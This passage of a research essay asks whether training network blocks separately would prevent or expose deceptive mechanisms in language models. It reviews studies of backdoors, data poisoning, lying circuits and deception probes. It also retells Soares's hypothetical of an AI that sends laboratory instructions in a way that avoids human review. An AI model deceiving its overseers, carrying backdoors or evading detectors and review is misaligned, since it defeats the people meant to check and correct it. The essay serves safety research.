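In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled a related method to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. With a module switched off, the model performed much like one trained without that subject. One training run produced all five versions they tested, using a fifth of the computation needed to train five models. LoRA, which adds small sets of weights to a finished model, did about as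 well in the main test, but the modules did better when several were on at once or when half the data had no labels.

Gradient routing thus makes chosen functions separable, which is one benefit people hope to get from local training. But an inspector learns only where the knowledge of biology is, not how the network uses it, and the designated region could be as hard to interpret as any other. The method also works only for subjects that someone has labeled.

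### Layers built from an explicit objective

White-box transformers start from an objective for each layer, as local training does, but use it in a different way. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) introduced a design called CRATE and argues that its layers are interpretable because each carries out a step of a well-understood optimisation. The objective is

$$\max_Z\;R(Z)-R^c(Z;U)-\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0$$

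Here $Z$ is the table of activations for all the tokens. $R(Z)$ estimates how many bits are needed to store the activations at a fixed precision, and $R^c(Z;U)$ estimates the same for their projections onto several smaller spaces, $U$. The last term counts nonzero activations. A high score means the tokens are spread out overall but compact within each smaller space, and few neurons are active.

Each CRATE layer first takes a step meant to lower $R^c$, and this step looks much like attention. The layer then makes the activations sparser. In the simplest case, it subtracts a fixed threshold from each activation and sets negative results to zero, so with a threshold of 0.5, $(3, 0.4, 1, 0.2)$ becomes $(2.5, 0, 0.5, 0)$. Sparsity is therefore built into CRATE's layers, whereas in forward-forward networks it emerged from the goodness objective.

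The objective determines the form of a layer, but end-to-end training on the final task sets the spaces $U$ and the other weights. Nothing therefore guarantees that a trained layer still performs the function it was designed for.

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) compared CRATE with GPT-2 models of the same depth. For each neuron, one language model read text excerpts and the neuron's activations on them, then wrote an explanation. Another model used the explanation to predict the activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, scaled so that 100 is a perfect match. One version of the test uses both random excerpts and those that activate the neuron most, a second uses only random excerpts, and a third uses much shorter excerpts.

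| Layers | Mixed, CRATE | Mixed, GPT-2 | Random, CRATE | Random, GPT-2 | Short, CRATE | Short, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

Bai and Ma's headline improvement of 103% comes from the six-layer models on random excerpts. At twelve layers, CRATE leads by less than half a point on the other two versions, and at one layer GPT-2 scores higher on all three. CRATE's lead on random excerpts in the deeper models suggests that its neurons respond less often to irrelevant text. But every score is low, so the explanations predicted most neurons poorly in both kinds of model.

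A sparse autoencoder made a much larger difference on the short excerpts. Adding one raised GPT-2's score by 38.1 points and CRATE's by 34.8. On the mixed excerpts, it raised GPT-2's score by 6.5 points and lowered CRATE's by 10.2. CRATE also predicts text somewhat less well than GPT-2. This may be partly because the twelve-layer CRATE has only 81 million parameters, while GPT-2 has 124 million.

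Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a more basic problem: the step that should compress the tokens does the opposite. $R^c$ is a sum of terms proportional to $\log\lambda$, where each $\lambda$ is at least 1 and grows as the tokens spread out. The derivation relies on the approximation

$$\log\lambda\approx(\lambda-1)-\frac{(\lambda-1)^2}{2}$$

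and then drops the first part. What remains goes down when $\lambda$ goes up. If $\lambda$ rises from 1.2 to 1.4, for instance, the logarithm rises from 0.18 to 0.34 but the remaining part falls from −0.02 to −0.08. A layer that lowers the remaining part therefore raises $R^c$. In a test with twelve untrained layers that used only this step, $R^c$ went up at every layer.

With the sparsifying step included, untrained image classifiers improved on the full objective over their first nine layers, but training then made almost every layer worse by that measure. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained layers compress too much, and that training counteracts this to preserve information the task needs. A strict local objective would have kept the layers to their assigned role, but it might also have caused the early information loss seen in locally trained classifiers. Adding the measure to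 the ordinary end-to-end loss as a penalty, which constrains the layers less strictly, made the classifiers more accurate.

### Costs and a missing comparison

| Method | Property it improves | Measured evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Small circuits | About 16 times smaller at equal training loss | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Gradient routing | Separable functions | 350 steps to relearn biology, against 50 after standard removal | Labels for some of the data, and 5 or 6% slower learning in one test |
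| White-box transformers | Selective neurons | 5.1 against 2.7 on random text at twelve layers, with little difference on the other tests | Somewhat worse prediction |

An end-to-end network can have small circuits or separable functions, and the evidence for both is stronger than anything measured in a locally trained language model. The evidence that it can have more selective neurons is weaker. Local training has a far smaller penalty than weight sparsity. Splitting language models into four isolated blocks raised perplexity by 6 to 11% in the largest experiments. Gradient routing has about as small a penalty as local training and gives the designer more control over what a part of the network learns.

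None of these papers compares its method with local training. Their baselines are dense models, models trained on filtered data, and methods applied after training. Sparse weights could also be combined with local training, since they don't require gradients to cross every block boundary. An experimenter could run the test of isolation described earlier on two equally sparse networks and compare their circuit sizes at equal task loss.

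## Would separate training keep deceptive mechanisms from forming?

One reason to want readable networks is to find deceptive mechanisms, meaning internal computation that produces misleading behaviour under some conditions and ordinary behaviour otherwise. A model with such a mechanism might answer honestly in every test and mislead people later, so testing its behaviour may not be enough. The hope that local training would help rests on four steps:

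1. A deceptive mechanism needs several parts, such as one that recognises the right moment and one that replaces the honest answer, and these parts sit in different blocks.
2. End-to-end gradients coordinate the parts, because the loss at the output rewards an early part for being useful to a later one.
3. Local objectives cut this coordination.
4. Local training therefore makes such mechanisms less likely to form, or at least easier to see.

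Nobody seems to have tested this conclusion. Researchers usually study deceptive mechanisms by planting a backdoor, which means training a network on examples where a trigger, such as a sticker in a photograph, is paired with an output they chose. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares a forward-forward or greedy layerwise network containing a planted backdoor with an end-to-end one. The available evidence covers only the separate steps of the argument.

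### A rule in 1% of the cases

A small example shows when the argument works. Suppose a network inspects photographs of machine parts, half of them sound ($s=1$) and half faulty ($s=-1$). One photograph in ten shows a red tag ($A=1$) and one in ten shows a chalk mark ($B=1$), independently, so 1% show both. The training target is $s$, except in photographs with both the tag and the mark, where it is $-s$.

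A network that only learns to judge parts gets 1% of the training cases wrong. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.056 nats, which it reaches when it gives its own judgement a probability of 99%. A network that also learns the rule can bring the loss close to zero.

Now train the first block alone to predict the target. If its lower layers can already detect $s$, $A$ and $B$, one more layer and a linear head can compute the whole rule:

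$$y=s-2\max(0,\;s+A+B-2)+2\max(0,\;-s+A+B-2)$$

For a sound part with both features, the first maximum is 1 and the second is 0, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1. With only one of the features, both maxima are 0 and the output is $s$. The block's own loss rewards learning this rule, so the block can learn it without a gradient from later blocks.

The hopeful argument is right if the first block is too simple. Suppose the block and its head can only add up their inputs. The red tag appears equally often with targets of 1 and −1, so by itself it doesn't help such a head. The block therefore gradually loses the tag, just as the layer in Sakamoto and Sato's example of two circles lost the vertical coordinate. The same happens to the chalk mark. The next block then receives only $s$, so however powerful it is, it can't tell the 1% of special cases from the rest, and the rule can't form. In an end-to-end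 version of this network, the second block's gradient would train the first to keep both features.

But the simple block would discard the features just as readily if they formed a useful rule, such as that two medicines are dangerous together though each is safe alone. Methods that reduce this early information loss, such as Wang and colleagues' reconstruction term, would also preserve the features that a harmful rule needs.

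A block can also retain part of the rule without computing all of it. Suppose a more capable first block can detect the tag but not the chalk mark. When the tag is present, the target is reversed one time in ten, so the block should make a less confident prediction. Using the tag this way lowers its best possible loss from 0.056 to 0.033 nats, so its local objective favors representing the tag. If enough detail about the chalk mark also reaches a later block, that block can complete the rule.

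### How many layers a mechanism needs

The first step of the argument assumes that deceptive mechanisms spread across blocks. One well-studied backdoor does span almost a whole network. Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer language model, contains a harmless trigger that its developers planted during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model switch from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the trigger's effect with activation patching in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 (counting from 0) combined the words into a signal, with no head responsible for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then persisted through the middle of the network, and the last layer turned it into a preference for French words.

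If this model consisted of four blocks of eight layers, the trigger would pass through all four, but most of that path also serves ordinary French. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied three Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. They listed the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing naturally in the same language. Depending on the model and language, about three to six heads were on both lists, whereas chance would give almost none. The information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

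Training may therefore have had to build only the part that recognises the Latin words specially for the backdoor. In the 8-billion-parameter model, that part would fit inside the first of four blocks. A local objective would probably reward it there, because the first block's head would have to predict the next token, which is French after the trigger.

Lying on instruction seems to be fairly compact too. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, another model with 32 layers, to give false answers to factual questions. Much of the computation happened at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. There, the model picked up the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. It used the result around layer 13, at the position that produces the first word of the reply. Switching off 12 of the model's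 1,024 attention heads reduced its false answers to about the rate at which it makes honest mistakes. Feedforward layers from the bottom of the network up to about layer 15 also mattered, so the whole mechanism wouldn't fit in one block of eight layers, but its most distinctive steps would. The model was lying on request, and a model that deceives for its own purposes might work differently.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that changing one block can be enough to install a backdoor. They changed only one group of four layers in a model with a billion parameters, and a trigger word then lowered the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%. This wasn't local training, because the layers learned from examples of the final output, with gradients passing through the frozen layers above. But it shows that four layers can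 hold the whole change in behaviour, provided the rest of the model can already produce the answers.

The assumption that a mechanism must span blocks is therefore weak for blocks of several layers, as in the more accurate local language models. It is more plausible for single-layer blocks. Gaperon-8B, for example, needed about five layers to combine its trigger words. But in earlier image classifiers and language models, single-layer blocks usually reduced accuracy more than larger blocks did.

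### Parts that were useful for something else

The second step assumes that gradients coordinate the parts of a mechanism. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that parts can combine into deception even if training never rewarded the combination. On this view, deceptiveness isn't a simple property of particular thoughts. If misleading its operators would help a system reach its goals, and the system is good at noticing useful facts, it may notice this and exploit it, using methods it learned for other purposes.

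Soares illustrates this with an invented story. An AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to stop whenever it begins to think about deceiving them. The AI notices that long instructions lead to delays. The delays happen because people check the instructions, but the AI can't think about the checks directly. Following general habits, it simplifies the problem and translates it into an abstract puzzle like those it solves in strategy games. It then searches for a solution to the puzzle and translates it back into a way of sending the instructions that avoids careful review. Every step was useful on other tasks, and no step looks deceptive by itself. Training the AI never to look at a problem from a new angle would prevent this, but would also make it much less capable.

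Soares calls the story's details unlikely and offers it as an illustration, not as evidence. If the general point is right, it considerably weakens the case for gradient isolation, because the parts combine while the system runs. Isolation doesn't change the forward pass, so later blocks can still use whatever earlier blocks output. Suppose one block learned to estimate delays, another to simplify problems and a third to search for solutions. An inspector might correctly approve each block and still miss what they do together, much as blocks that each remove noise well can fail as a language model when joined.

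Gradient isolation might still make such combinations rarer, because blocks trained separately may not be able to use one another's outputs. That protection would shrink as engineers got better at making the blocks work together. A designer could also give each block a narrow task, leaving fewer general-purpose parts to recombine, but most local methods tested so far give every block the same broad task.

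*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measured a similar effect across stages of training rather than blocks of a network. It examined attackers who each tamper with the data for one stage of a language model's later training. Attacks that looked negligible one at a time could succeed together, although in one arrangement an untouched stage in between largely suppressed the earlier attack. The paper concludes that checking each stage by itself is unreliable. These attackers were working towards the same result, unlike the parts in Soares's story, but checking each block by itself may be unreliable for a similar reason.

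### What every block learns from

Cutting gradients between blocks does little good if every block's own objective rewards the misleading behaviour. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing this in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*. In one experiment, they added a small square to 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and labelled those images with a class chosen by the attacker. They then measured how often the square caused a trained classifier to assign new images to that class.

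One method divides the network into a large lower part and a few final layers. It first trains the lower part without labels, by matching differently distorted versions of the same image. It then freezes that part and trains only the final layers on the labels. Finally, it removes the labels that look least trustworthy and fine-tunes the whole network.

| Training | Trigger works | Accuracy on ordinary images |
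|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, with labels | 100% | 94.9% |
| Full method, but lower part learns from labels | 100% | 93.7% |
| Lower part learns without labels, then stays frozen | 5.2% | 82.3% |
| Full method | 1.0% | 92.4% |

The second row suggests that separating the two parts is not enough to protect a network, although Huang and colleagues credit the separation. When the lower part learned from the labels, it learned the trigger, and the later steps did not remove it. Training the lower part on an objective that made the trigger useless did help. Without labels, nothing tied the square to the chosen class, and the strong distortions damaged the pattern itself. The full method also let gradients cross the whole network at the end, and the backdoor still did not form.

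Most local classifiers train every block on the labels, so they resemble the second row more than the third. The comparison is loose, since Huang and colleagues' lower part was nearly a whole network trained by ordinary backpropagation. Self-supervised blocks, such as those of Greedy InfoMax, might resist this kind of trigger better, but they wouldn't be immune. Researchers have also developed backdoor attacks on learning without labels, including the one in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022).

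A poorly matched test can make locally trained networks look more robust than they are. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) examined a different kind of attack, adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that mislead a finished network. It used networks whose neurons communicate in pulses, and the locally trained ones resisted standard attacks better than those trained with backpropagation. But the standard attacks rely on gradients and were a poor fit for some local methods, and an attack designed with local training in mind was much stronger. A fair backdoor comparison would likewise need triggers suited to both kinds of network.

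Language models raise the same problem in a less artificial form, because every block in a typical local model learns to predict human writing, which contains a lot of lying. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* argues that this is where language models get the ability to deceive. Deceiving someone well takes a plausible, consistent story and some idea of what the other person believes. The essay argues that if later training mistakenly rewards deceit, the model is much more likely to reuse what it learned from people than to invent the skill again. If so, training the blocks separately would not remove the source of the skill, because each block's loss still falls when it predicts a liar's next words more accurately.

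Training blocks on targets from a teacher can bring in a deceptive mechanism more directly. In Ramadan and colleagues' method, each block learns to reproduce what a section of an end-to-end teacher model does. If the teacher had a deceptive mechanism spread over four blocks, four separately trained blocks could each copy a quarter of it. The copied parts could work together without any gradient passing between the blocks, because the teacher's end-to-end training had already coordinated them.

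### Separate learners with separate losses

A more promising idea is to train the parts of a system on different losses, so that pressure to behave well can't distort the part an inspector reads. Steven Byrnes makes a similar argument in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

Suppose developers build a detector for deceptive thoughts inside a model and penalise the model whenever the detector fires. Training can lower the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or by changing its internal representations until the detector no longer recognises deception. In the second case, the developers may lose their means of checking for deception. This danger is well known, and Byrnes agrees that doing this to a language model in the obvious way is almost certainly a bad idea.

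Byrnes thinks brains avoid the most direct form of this problem because they learn beliefs and desires separately. In a simplified version, one part learns to predict the world, and another learns to score the first part's thoughts and plans as good or bad. A detector reads the predicting part and affects the reward. But the reward trains only the scoring part, so no gradient changes the predictions to fool the detector.

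This differs from ordinary local training, in which the blocks are separate but usually have the same kind of loss. If every block learned from a reward that included the detector's output, each block's layers could learn to evade the detector. Sequentially trained concept bottleneck models are closer to what Byrnes has in mind because the label loss can't change the concept block, although leakage is still possible.

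Byrnes doesn't claim that the arrangement is safe. In a correction from February 2026, Byrnes describes a system that already has two deceptive plans available, one that the detector catches and one that it misses. The reward wouldn't directly create the second plan, but if the system happened to try it, the reward would make the system more likely to try it again. Byrnes also sees no such division between beliefs and desires in today's language models. A commenter on the essay suggested using gradient routing to apply the detector's reward only to the weights responsible for desires, but noted that such weights may not exist.

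The argument gives separation narrower support than the original hope did. Deception could still form, but training would have one fewer way to hide it, provided the part under inspection never learns from the inspector's verdict.

### Fine-tuning and generated text

Even if local pretraining kept a deceptive mechanism from forming, later training could add it. Developers normally fine-tune a language model after pretraining, by training it on good answers or rewarding answers that people prefer. Fine-tuning is usually end-to-end, even for some networks whose blocks were first trained separately, so it restores the coordination between blocks that local training removed.

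*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* treats this later stage, fine-tuning, as the riskiest. If the people who rate answers slightly prefer subtle flattery, a model that already knows how to flatter and how to appear honest could earn higher ratings by combining the two. The essay proposes identifying the circuits for deceit before fine-tuning, then checking many snapshots of the model for increased activity in any of them. If activity increases, it recommends restarting fine-tuning rather than editing the circuits, because editing might only teach the model to deceive in a less recognisable way. The boundaries between blocks in a locally trained model would be convenient places for these checks, although fine-tuning could change how information is stored there.

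Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove an existing mechanism either. Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor still worked on about 60% of unsafe requests after further safety training. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that whether a planted behaviour survives ordinary fine-tuning depends partly on which layers hold it. Removing a backdoor from some blocks therefore doesn't show that the other blocks are free of backdoors.

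Generated text also connects the blocks. Activations move only upwards through a network, but each token a language model writes becomes input to the first block at the next step, so the last block can influence the first. A model could produce part of a plan in one sentence and use it several sentences later, even if no single pass through the network contained the whole plan. Stopping gradients between blocks doesn't remove this loop, and rewarding complete answers can train the steps to work together. People can at least read the text, though they can't be certain that the words carry only their ordinary meaning.

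### Reading an answer at every boundary

The best remaining reply is that auxiliary heads can help with inspection by showing where an answer changes. If the first two heads of a language model answer a question correctly and the third gives a false answer, an inspector knows roughly which block to examine without needing a collection of labelled lies.

Detectors trained on labelled lies often miss new kinds of lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) fitted probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of a 24-billion-parameter model. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary linear probes averaged 0.47 on four kinds of deception absent from their training data. Separate probes trained on examples of each kind, using the model's reaction to a follow-up question about whether it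 had been deceptive, averaged 0.93, so the information was present even though the ordinary probes missed it.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) also found, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, that no single probe suited every kind of deception. The best single probe raised the score by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108.

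The best depth for detecting deception also varies. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that probes for deceptive arguments were near chance in early layers, did best in the middle and got slightly worse towards the end. They also found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that carried information about deception, so removing one would leave many others. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that the true-or-false answer a model was about to give was easiest to read around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. Moustafa and colleagues got better results at 66% depth when a model misrepresented itself, and at 20% depth when it gave false answers to multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. A designer who chose block boundaries to catch one kind of deception could easily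 place them badly for another.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified information on records of AI agents at work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe read one model's activations while that model processed another model's records, so it detected signs of deception in the records, not the mechanism that produced the deception.

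The Latin trigger is a case where built-in heads might reveal more than probes. Kulumba and colleagues' probes for French worked well on ordinary French text at every layer. After the trigger, though, they classified the activations as English through much of the upper half of the network, even though disrupting the signal at those layers removed the switch to French. If the first block of a local model recognised the trigger, training would directly push its head to predict French, and an inspector could see the change at the first boundary. But a local objective doesn't prevent a block from carrying other signals. An early block could pass the three Latin words upward without combining them, and a later block could combine them.

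A shared objective can also remove the contrast between heads that makes them useful. In the machine parts example, if the first block learns the whole rule, its head and every head above it give the reversed answer, so the inspector sees no disagreement. An end-to-end network might retain more evidence of the reversal, because it has no loss pushing its early layers towards the false answer. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* suggests that models told to lie keep the facts in their activations and change the answer late. Locally trained language models may be more likely to settle on the false answer early, since their first block already does most of the predicting.

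The heads reveal a conditional mechanism only on inputs that meet its condition. If 1% of photographs contain both the red tag and the chalk mark, an inspector who looks at 100 random photographs has a 63% chance of seeing at least one with both. If only one in a million contains both, the chance is about 0.01%, however readable the boundaries are.
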